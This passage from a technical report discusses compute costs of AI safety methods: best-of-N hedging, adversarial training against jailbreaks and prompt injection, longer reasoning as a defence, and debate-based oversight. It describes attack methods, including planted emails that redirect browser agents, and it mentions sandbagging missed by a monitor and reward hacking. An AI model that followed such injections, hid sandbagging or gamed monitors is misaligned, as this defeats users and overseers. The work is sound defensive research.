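Other methods hedge in simpler ways. Khalaf and colleagues study "soft" best-of-N, which picks one of the N answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. In a test where the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, a well-chosen amount of randomness gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N once there were around 50 draws. Choosing that amount requires a sample of answers with trustworthy scores, perhaps from a judge too expensive for everyday use. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes answers unfamiliar to the reward model. Its accuracy on GSM8K kept improving with more draws, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives a rule that estimates the benefit of each N from data and uses a single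 draw unless the data clearly support an improvement.

Hedging helps when the reward model's errors are concentrated among extreme scores, but it doesn't remove the floor in the filter example, because a filter that consistently accepts a certain kind of harmful answer will accept it at any N.

### Stopping early

Most of the compute in best-of-N goes to answers that the system throws away. Sun and colleagues reduce this waste by scoring answers before the model has finished them. In their example, a model is asked how to steal money from a bank account. One answer opens with a warning that this is illegal, and another opens with how hackers usually start. The reward model scored the first opening higher than the second (2.92 against −1.88), and it ranked the finished answers in the same order (8.19 against −0.50).

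The Speculative Rejection method starts as many answers as one chip's memory can hold. Whenever the memory is nearly full, it scores the unfinished answers, drops the worst and continues with the rest. On a set of ordinary user requests, best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 chips to reach the same reward in a similar time. In one case with 1,000 answers, a perfectly chosen cutoff would have saved 85.5% of the tokens, but a real system can't know that cutoff in advance. The savings are also measured against very large values of N, so a company that draws four answers can save much less.

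Another approach is to stop drawing once an answer is good enough. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) reports the same reward as best-of-N with 15–35% fewer answers. But drawing answers one at a time makes the user wait for each of them. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) compromise by using at most two batches. The system draws a second batch only if the best answer in the first scores poorly, and is less likely to do so if the first batch took a long time. In simulations, this method matched best-of-N's reward with a lower combined total of compute and waiting time.

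Yano and colleagues' rule saves compute and avoids overoptimization. After at least 32 draws, it estimates N* from the scores alone and stops if the system has already drawn that many answers. Where extra draws reduced accuracy, the rule improved it while drawing far fewer answers.

*Saffron-1* (2025) found that advanced search methods that work well for reasoning used compute less efficiently than plain best-of-N for safety, because they call the reward model so often. The paper proposes a reward model that scores many possible next steps in one call.

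### Training the model to imitate its own best answers

A developer can also draw many answers during training rather than for every query. Distillation trains a model to produce in one draw what it would produce with best-of-N. The simplest version collects the winning answers and fine-tunes the model on them, as Meta did for Llama 2. *BOND* (2024) instead works out how likely best-of-N is to return each possible answer and trains the model to match those probabilities.

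The compute rules from the first section can be used to estimate how soon distillation saves compute. With N = 16, producing one token of a winning answer takes 16 × 2 = 32 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6 more, for a total of 38. Using best-of-16 in everyday service takes 15 × 2 = 30 extra operations per parameter for every token the user receives. If we leave out the scorer's compute, distillation on a billion tokens therefore saves compute after the first 1.3 billion tokens of use, which is a tiny amount of traffic for a popular model.

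This assumes that one round of training is enough and that the imitation is good. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a single round can make the model at most as good as best-of-N applied to the original model. Further improvement requires more rounds, each with new draws. Another option is to keep using best-of-N after training and train the model to do well under it, which requires multiple draws both during training and in use. Each training update then needs N new answers, which *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) says takes a prohibitive amount of compute for large N.

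Distillation also copies the reward model's mistakes into the distilled model. It removes the guarantee that no answer becomes more than N times as likely, because nobody can be sure how the training generalizes to new prompts. A developer that distills its model would still want to filter the final answers, partly because attackers can draw many answers too.

### Do better reward models lower the floor?

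Larger reward models seem to tolerate more selection. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and larger reward models led to better true quality. But reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A smaller reward model can also work better than a larger one. For Phi-3-Mini, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-RM gave a much larger improvement on MATH than the 7-billion-parameter Armo-RM did.

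More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best true quality that any N up to 8,192 could achieve. It grew roughly with the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40%. (For the smallest reward model, log M itself fitted almost equally well, which would be somewhat more optimistic.)

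Their theory also implies that making full use of more data takes more compute per answer. The KL divergence should grow in step with log M, where M is the amount of data. For a large number of draws N, the divergence is close to log N − 1, so N should grow about in proportion to M. Ten times as much data would then require roughly ten times as many draws for every prompt.

These experiments measure average quality, so they don't directly show how quickly a filter's miss rate falls. The filter's improvement also has to be weighed against any change in the answers it judges. A stronger model may produce fewer unsafe answers, which lowers the floor, but the rest may be harder to recognize. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model exploited a fixed reward model no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one did. That is encouraging, but it covers only two small models, neither of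 which had an incentive to deceive the judge.

An early experiment by Anthropic suggests that rejection sampling doesn't always work better on larger models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), people tried to provoke harmful answers from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF were harder to attack the larger they were, but models that relied on rejection sampling showed no such trend.

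## Adversarial training and longer reasoning as defences against attack

The people who attacked Anthropic's models in that experiment could keep trying new prompts until one worked. A developer can run the same kind of search before release and train the model on whatever breaks it, which is called adversarial training. A developer can also let a reasoning model work for longer before it answers, which gives it more chance to detect an attack. This longer reasoning uses extra compute on every answer, unlike adversarial training, which uses it once.

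### The search inside the training loop

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average loss small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst inputs an attacker could produce:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, f is the model with parameters θ, L is the loss, and δ is a change the attacker may make to the input. The inner part searches for the δ that gives the highest loss, and the outer part updates θ so that the model still gives the right answer.

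Nobody can find the worst change exactly, so the inner part searches for it in K steps. Each step needs a forward and backward pass to work out how to alter the input, and updating the model then needs one more. An iteration of adversarial training therefore takes K + 1 times as much compute as an ordinary one, as *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) explains. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes one of the earliest versions, which used a single step and so about doubled the compute.

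The multiple can be somewhat lower for a language model. A training step takes 6N operations per token for a model with N parameters, but the search can skip the about 2N operations that calculate how each parameter should change. Ten search steps at 4N each and one update at 6N come to 46N, or 7.7 times an ordinary step instead of 11.

The multiple applies only to the part of training that includes the search. If fine-tuning takes 1% of a model's training compute and all of it uses adversarial training with a ten-step search, total training compute rises by at most 10%.

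Researchers found ways to remove most of this overhead for images. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) uses each backward pass both to update the parameters and to alter the image. It trains on the same batch several times in a row so that the alterations can build up, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset, which keeps total compute close to that of ordinary training.

### Altering activations instead of text

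Searching for adversarial inputs is much harder with text than with images, because an attacker can't adjust a word by a small amount as they can a pixel, so the search has to try many replacements for each token. One widely used attack, GCG, evaluates the model about 2,570 times for a single prompt.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) searches for attacks by altering the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network, instead of the text itself. These numbers can change by any small amount, so the search can work as it does for images. Ten steps of the search took 20 passes per example (ten forward and ten backward), compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that searches through text. Over the whole of training, R2D2 needed 299 times as much compute.

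Attackers can't enter altered embeddings in a chat window, so training on them is useful only if it also makes a model resist text attacks. It largely did in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. One test attack, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% against a comparable model trained on altered embeddings. Phi-3-Mini resisted every attack in the main tests, but these used only 40 harmful requests, so its true failure rate could still be several percent.

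Adversarial training can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones, depending on how they are phrased. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also phrased as commands, and it would answer some harmful requests if they were phrased politely. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless requests. Common capability tests had missed the problem because they don't use the chat format.

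Across seven versions of one model trained with different settings, stronger alterations made the model more robust but also lowered its score on a broad knowledge test. At the extreme, the model was very robust but had no useful ability left.

### How robustness changes with size and compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how attack and defense scale. They fine-tuned models from two families, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly for simple classification tasks such as recognizing spam. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input to make the model give the wrong answer. Classification differs greatly from what a chatbot does, but it makes success easy to define and allows a fair comparison between tiny models and large ones.

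Size alone was an unreliable defense. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models take more compute to attack, partly because each attempt requires running them, but they aren't correspondingly harder to jailbreak.

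Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and normal examples. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on normal inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more total compute, because each round used more.

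On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the model's pretraining compute cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%. The attack used 0.0001% of pretraining compute.

Attackers can increase their compute too. Suppose the attack compute A needed for a fixed success rate grows as a power of the defense compute D:

A = c × D^s

In these experiments s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their compute. If s were 0.5, an attacker could cancel out a doubling of defense compute by using 41% more compute. But the curve was higher for larger models, so the attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defense compute. If this trend continued far enough, attacking would take more compute than defending.

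The extrapolation is uncertain, and the totals don't account for how often each side has to do the work. The developer trains the model once and protects every user, while this kind of attacker has to search again for each input. But an attacker who finds one jailbreak that works on many requests can share it without using more compute.

The larger limitation is that developers don't know which attacks to train against. These experiments trained models against strings at the end of the input. When the string appeared 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones lost more. When it appeared at the beginning, resistance didn't reliably transfer at any size.

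### Training automated attackers

Developers can deal with unknown attacks by building better attackers themselves. Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the company's browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection, often several times, before producing a final version.

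OpenAI builds this attacker from its frontier models, so it improves as they do. It can also see the agent's full reasoning, which outside attackers can't. It found kinds of attack that human testers had missed, including some that led the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps. In one attack, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. The post doesn't give attack success rates before and after this training. OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

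In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) give figures for a smaller, public version. They first tried altering embeddings, but this didn't work well against prompt injection. They then had one language model write injections and another judge how close each came to succeeding. The search tried 240 injections for each of about 19,000 training examples, in 30 rounds of 8. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips, or 288 chip-hours, not counting the calls to Google's models that wrote and judged the attacks.

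They also changed the training objective. The usual method penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior, as in the RLHF formula for InstructGPT. But when an input contains an injection, the original behavior is often to obey it, so the penalty partly preserves the fault. Chen and colleagues replaced the reference with

π_target(answer | attacked input) = π₀(answer | same input without the attack)

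where π₀ is the original model. The penalty now pulls the model toward what it would have answered if nobody had attacked it.

The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded on instruction-following tests. The evolving attack tries up to 800 injections per case, and the trained attacker tries ten. Neither attack appeared in training.

| Training | Llama 8B, evolving attack | Llama 8B, trained attacker | Qwen 27B, evolving attack | Qwen 27B, trained attacker |
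|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Simple, fixed attacks | 89.1% | 95.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Adversarial training, usual objective | 29.2% | 23.5% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial training, new objective | 12.3% | 7.0% | 13.3% | 1.8% |

For Qwen, Chen and colleagues reused the attacks they had found against Llama instead of repeating the search, and training took 56 chip-hours. The full procedure would have taken about 970 if its compute grew in proportion to model size. Reuse may lose some protection, since the evolving attack worked much more often on Qwen than on Llama with the usual objective, but the difference nearly disappeared with the new objective.

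Training didn't reduce Qwen's ordinary ability. Its average score on six tests was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after, so the trade-off that Xhonneux and colleagues observed isn't inevitable. The protection also extended to agents, although the training data contained no agent tasks. On a test of agents that use tools, attackers allowed up to 800 attempts per case succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for the version trained on simple attacks. Most of the successful injections that Chen and colleagues examined resembled social engineering, presenting the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task.

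Better models help outside attackers as well as developers. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help build such attacks, while several Chinese open-weight models agreed. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could keep an advantage by reserving the strongest attack generators for defense. That advantage would last only while developers have better models than attackers do, and open-weight models are currently months behind.

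### McAleer's case for high-compute alignment

The AI researcher Stephen McAleer argues that safety methods have to use much more compute to keep up with capabilities. Noam Brown, another researcher, presented the argument on McAleer's behalf and added his own disagreements. According to Brown in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, McAleer contrasts older models, which received a short period of RLHF after pretraining, with newer ones trained by large-scale reinforcement learning on long tasks. McAleer expects the resulting agents to be more capable, more focused on goals and harder to align.

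McAleer rejects two responses that take little compute. The first is to add a little alignment training at the end, but a model might learn to tell that training apart from real work and behave well only when it recognizes the training. The second is to have smaller, more trustworthy models monitor the agent, but McAleer thinks agents will eventually outsmart them.

He therefore wants alignment methods that improve with compute as the agents do, and he wants developers to apply them throughout reinforcement learning. His main proposal is a robust grader, a model that judges whether an agent did a task properly or cheated. The developer trains it in a contest with a second model:

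1. The second model, called the generator, produces a record of work that is meant to fool the grader.
2. The grader judges whether the record contains cheating.
3. A trusted source reveals the right answer.
4. Training rewards the grader for judging correctly and the generator for fooling it.

This follows the same min-max formula, and the generator does the inner search. The developer would then use the finished grader to score agents during reinforcement learning and to monitor them afterwards.

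Step 3 is the weak point. For some programming tasks, a developer can check solutions against a reliable set of hidden tests. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether a research report is misleading or a business plan is sound. Brown points out that the grader might become very robust on tasks with known answers but be unreliable on the rest, where developers need it most. The experiments on attacks give mixed evidence about whether robustness transfers from the cases used in training to other cases. Training on simple instructions protected Chen and colleagues' agents, but training against strings at the end of an input didn't protect Howe and colleagues' models against strings at the beginning.

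Brown accepts that more capable agents make alignment much harder, but disagrees with McAleer on two points. He thinks large-scale reinforcement learning amplifies familiar problems, such as reward hacking, rather than creating a fundamentally different one. He also thinks smaller, weaker models may be able to monitor larger ones, because monitoring a task is easier than doing it, though he calls McAleer's concern valid.

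The disagreement about monitors matters because a monitor's overhead shrinks relative to the agent's compute only if the monitor can grow more slowly than the agent. Small classifiers already block attacks on much larger models, which supports Brown's view for fairly recognizable kinds of misuse. Astra's hidden sandbagging is less encouraging, since OpenAI's monitor mostly missed it. But monitoring is easier than acting only when the record contains the evidence the monitor needs, and Astra's reasoning mostly left that evidence out, so a larger monitor reading the same text might not have done much better.

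McAleer's approach would also change how the alignment tax scales. A short period of RLHF can take a falling share of compute as models grow, but an alignment method that has to grow in step with reinforcement learning takes a constant share of the reinforcement learning budget. Adversarial training has succeeded with 0.001% of pretraining compute, or a few hundred chip-hours, which suggests that some robustness needs much less compute than this. But those experiments concern outside attackers with clearly defined goals, so they provide little evidence about an agent that has learned to cheat.

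### Longer reasoning as a defense

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning protects a model from attack. They varied the amount of reasoning by two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and the amount of effort by the attacker. They didn't adversarially train the models for these tasks or, in the text experiments, tell them to watch out for attacks.

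The simplest tasks were arithmetic problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker could write anything there. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7. One attack filled the space with many examples of the wrong behavior. Another used a language model that learned from each failure and had up to 25 attempts.

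Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but for any fixed amount of effort, the success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the rate rose first, probably because a model that hardly reasons can't follow the attacker's more complicated instructions. Longer reasoning also brought the success rate to zero in most tests with instructions planted on web pages.

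Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker seeking help with misuse could leave out the obviously harmful purpose and ask for general information on the same subject. A model can reasonably answer such a question under its rules, and more reasoning doesn't change that. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the rules the model followed and those used by the program that scored its answers. They compare a reasoning model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't repair a law full of loopholes.

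Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
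| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

At the highest level of reasoning, attackers had to do about twice as much work. That is a useful improvement, but it falls far short of the near-zero attack success rates on arithmetic, and determined people still succeeded at every level of reasoning.

Unlike most defences, longer reasoning generally makes a model better at ordinary tasks, so its only drawbacks are the extra compute and waiting time. The developer also doesn't have to guess the attack in advance. Longer reasoning improves robustness, whereas earlier comparisons linked more pretraining compute to lower scores on jailbreak tests.

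Attackers can target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that shortened o1-mini's reasoning and made it easier to fool, though the prompt worked much less well on o1-preview. Developers can at least detect unusually short reasoning. A model can also get stuck in long, unproductive reasoning, which Zaremba and colleagues call "nerd sniping". At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. An attacker who could cause nerd sniping would make the model less safe and raise the developer's bill.

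### When the attacker can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning directly, making a model answer when it reached the limit and adding "Wait," to make it continue if it stopped early.

Raising the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens helped QwQ-32B resist about 75% of prompt injections, up from about 35%, and about 80% of attempts to extract a secret from the prompt, up from about 60%. Its resistance to openly harmful requests hardly changed, which agrees with the earlier results on ambiguous rules.

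The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. By this standard, the model R1-Qwen-14B resisted about 90% of injections with 100 tokens of reasoning and less than 20% with 16,000. Their explanation is simple probability. If each token has at least a small chance p of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

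1 − (1 − p)^L

With p equal to one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. With prompt injection, the attacker usually wants the agent to take an action, and a model may mention a planted instruction in its reasoning and then reject it. The measured fall to 20% therefore probably overstates the practical danger of injections.

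Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models use tools while they reason, so a bad intermediate step can have real effects before the final answer. Attackers can also sometimes get a model to reveal hidden reasoning.

### Does reasoning help robust models most?

Longer reasoning was less effective against altered images. On a set of images made to fool chatbots, a version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46%, and 39% at the highest level of reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra inference compute helps more when the attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. A model can't follow a rule about an image it can't interpret, however long it reasons. Adversarial training makes altered images more familiar to a model, so if they are right, models that are already robust should gain most from longer reasoning.

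The table compares three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. It shows how many images each model classified correctly when it answered immediately and when it first reasoned for up to 500 tokens.

| Adversarial training | Normal images, at once | Normal images, with reasoning | Altered images, at once | Altered images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
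| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning improved accuracy on altered images by 6.5 percentage points without adversarial training and by 9.5 and 11 points with it. McDonald and colleagues count only the gains with adversarial training as statistically significant, but the test used 200 images, so the three gains are hard to tell apart. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained only 0.5 and 5 points on a harder version of the test, so their size didn't make up for the lack of adversarial training.

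Better evidence comes from a stronger attack, in which the attacker could see inside the model and alter the image step by step. The researchers added "compute" crudely, by repeating a warning in the prompt up to five times. At the largest alteration size, the warnings raised the average number of steps needed to fool the undefended model only from 6.2 to 7.4, but raised it from 25 to 63 for the most robust model.

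The table also shows a performance tax. Before reasoning, the two robust models were about 8 percentage points less accurate on normal images than the undefended model. With reasoning, they slightly exceeded the undefended model's original score, so by Leike's measure the tax was the extra inference compute needed to match that score.

Chen and colleagues' results on prompt injection suggest the same thing, although their experiments weren't designed to test this hypothesis. Turning on reasoning had essentially no effect on the undefended Qwen model. In one large set of agent tasks, it followed 50.8% of injections with reasoning off and 52.4% with it on. In another set, it followed 26.9% and 26.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute their gains mainly to prompts that explicitly told the model not to follow instructions in the data. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a rule it has been given much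 more than it helps the model come up with one.

Chen and colleagues also used another method to safety-train a reasoning version of the model. Training on their strong attacks instead of weak ones reduced the share of successful injections in the larger set from 48.4% to 15.5%. Both resulting models reasoned before acting, so the improvement came from the training data.

### Paying once or paying per answer

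The compute rules give a rough estimate of when each defense uses less compute. Suppose a developer trains adversarially on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens, and tries 240 attacks on each example. Running the model on the attacks takes 240 × 2N operations per token, and the update takes 6N, for a total of about 4.9 billion × N. Writing 1,000 more tokens of reasoning takes 2,000N operations per answer. Longer reasoning therefore uses less compute until the model has given about 2.4 million answers, or about 7 million if the models that write and judge the attacks each use as much compute as the model under attack.

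A popular service would reach that number quickly. The break-even point depends on how often the developer has to repeat the training, but not on the size of the model, because N appears on both sides. Each new model needs at least the update, and each new kind of attack may need a new search. Even 100 such runs would take less compute than the extra reasoning for a billion answers.

An advantage of longer reasoning is that a developer can adjust its length for each answer. If an agent reasons at length only before the 1% of actions that could do serious harm, such as sending money or deleting files, the break-even point rises to 240 million answers. The developer can also respond to a new attack immediately by raising the reasoning limit while it prepares the next round of training.

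## Debate and other ways for weaker judges to supervise stronger models

McAleer's grader needs a trusted source of right answers, which many tasks lack. Scalable oversight methods let a weaker judge, human or AI, supervise a stronger model without such a source. A leading proposal is debate, in which two copies of the strong model argue and the weaker judge decides who won.

### How a debate works

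Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a game for training models:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards each debater for winning.

In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess Bob's reply but doesn't have to think of the passport problem independently. The debate also stays short because it follows one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice.

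Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater does best by giving an honest answer from the start. Irving and colleagues say experiments must determine whether the claim holds for a given kind of question. In their first experiment, debaters chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

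Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Many recent experiments also use a simpler form of debate in which one model proposes an answer and a second model, the critic, looks for faults in it.

### What a debate costs

Suppose a model answers a question in 1,000 tokens with no supervision. In a debate, two copies each write an answer of that length and three statements of 300 tokens, so the transcript is 3,800 tokens long. Each debater writes half of the transcript and reads the other half, so together they process 7,600 tokens. A judge with a tenth of the parameters reads the whole transcript, which adds the equivalent of 380 tokens. The debate therefore takes about 8 times the compute of the unsupervised answer, and the judge accounts for 5% of the total.

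A single critique takes much less compute. If the critic reads the 1,000-token answer and writes 200 tokens, and the same judge reads both, the total is about 2.3 times the compute of the answer alone. Both ratios stay the same as models grow if the judge grows in proportion. If the judge stays the same size, the ratios fall slightly, because the judge accounts for only a small share of the compute.

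A developer can limit this compute to training. Once the model has learned to give answers that would win a debate, it can stop after step 2 and answer directly.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reported its costs in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, the group generated 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These roughly 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $500 per question, or one cent per call. Judging the results with a smaller open model cost about $3, partly because the judge wrote only one token each time. The group generated this many arguments for research, and a debate with one answer, one critique and one rebuttal would cost about three cents.

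With a human judge, time becomes the main constraint. The 3,800-token transcript is about 2,850 words, or 11 minutes of reading at 250 words per minute. Reading a million debates in a training run would take 190,000 hours. Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model on a sample of human verdicts and letting it judge the rest. If people judged 1% of the debates, they would need 1,900 hours. However, the debaters could exploit the reward model's errors.

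### What the theory guarantees

Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one model shows this judge a solution, the judge can settle any question whose answer is easy to check. If two models debate, and the debate can be longer for longer questions, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

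Counting the prime numbers below 2^40, or about a trillion, shows how this works. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until, after 40 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime. In all, the judge does some simple addition and checks one number instead of a trillion.

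The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes in the steps it checks. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a theory of oversight should focus on learning, since a proof that honest play wins doesn't show that training will produce it.

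Unlimited computing power is an especially unrealistic assumption, because an honest Alice has to count the primes before she can defend the total. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that limit her work too. The honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, and can win even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. The protocols also work for AI systems that behave partly at random. However, the guarantee covers only problems that an honest model could work through in a polynomial number of steps.

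A dishonest debater may still win with an obfuscated argument, one so complicated that nobody can find the mistake. The argument might have 100 steps, one of which is false, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to point to the false step.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, with progress on this problem. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability, so an honest estimator doesn't have to identify which one is false. If the estimator gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. The prover then has to dispute one of the estimates, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

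This protocol assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of their steps change slightly. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 90%. Some true claims may have no stable argument that a model can find. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on long reasoning tasks and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

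### When a critic helps a weak judge

Early experiments often used questions about a long text that only the debaters could read. Debate did better than consultancy on these questions, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too, so part of the benefit came from debaters quoting useful passages. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested weak language models as judges of stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

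In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what separates the successes from the failures. In their experiments, a strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The table shows the improvement over consultancy in the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the answer itself.

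| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
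| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two cases where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is valuable in training because rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to produce more of them.

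*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge. Five pairs of models are too few to locate that minimum. The judge's own success at solving the problems doesn't seem to be a good measure of this capability, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own but still benefited greatly from a critic.

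Rebuttals made almost no difference, as judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. For labeling answers, a single critique at 2.3 times the compute of an answer may therefore work as well as a full debate at 8 times. The gain from debate wasn't just a result of using more compute, at least on programming, where adding a second consultant still worked less well than debate for the Qwen pair that benefited from debate.

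### How oversight scales with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as models become more capable. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight:

- In Debate, the overseer judges which of two debaters is right.
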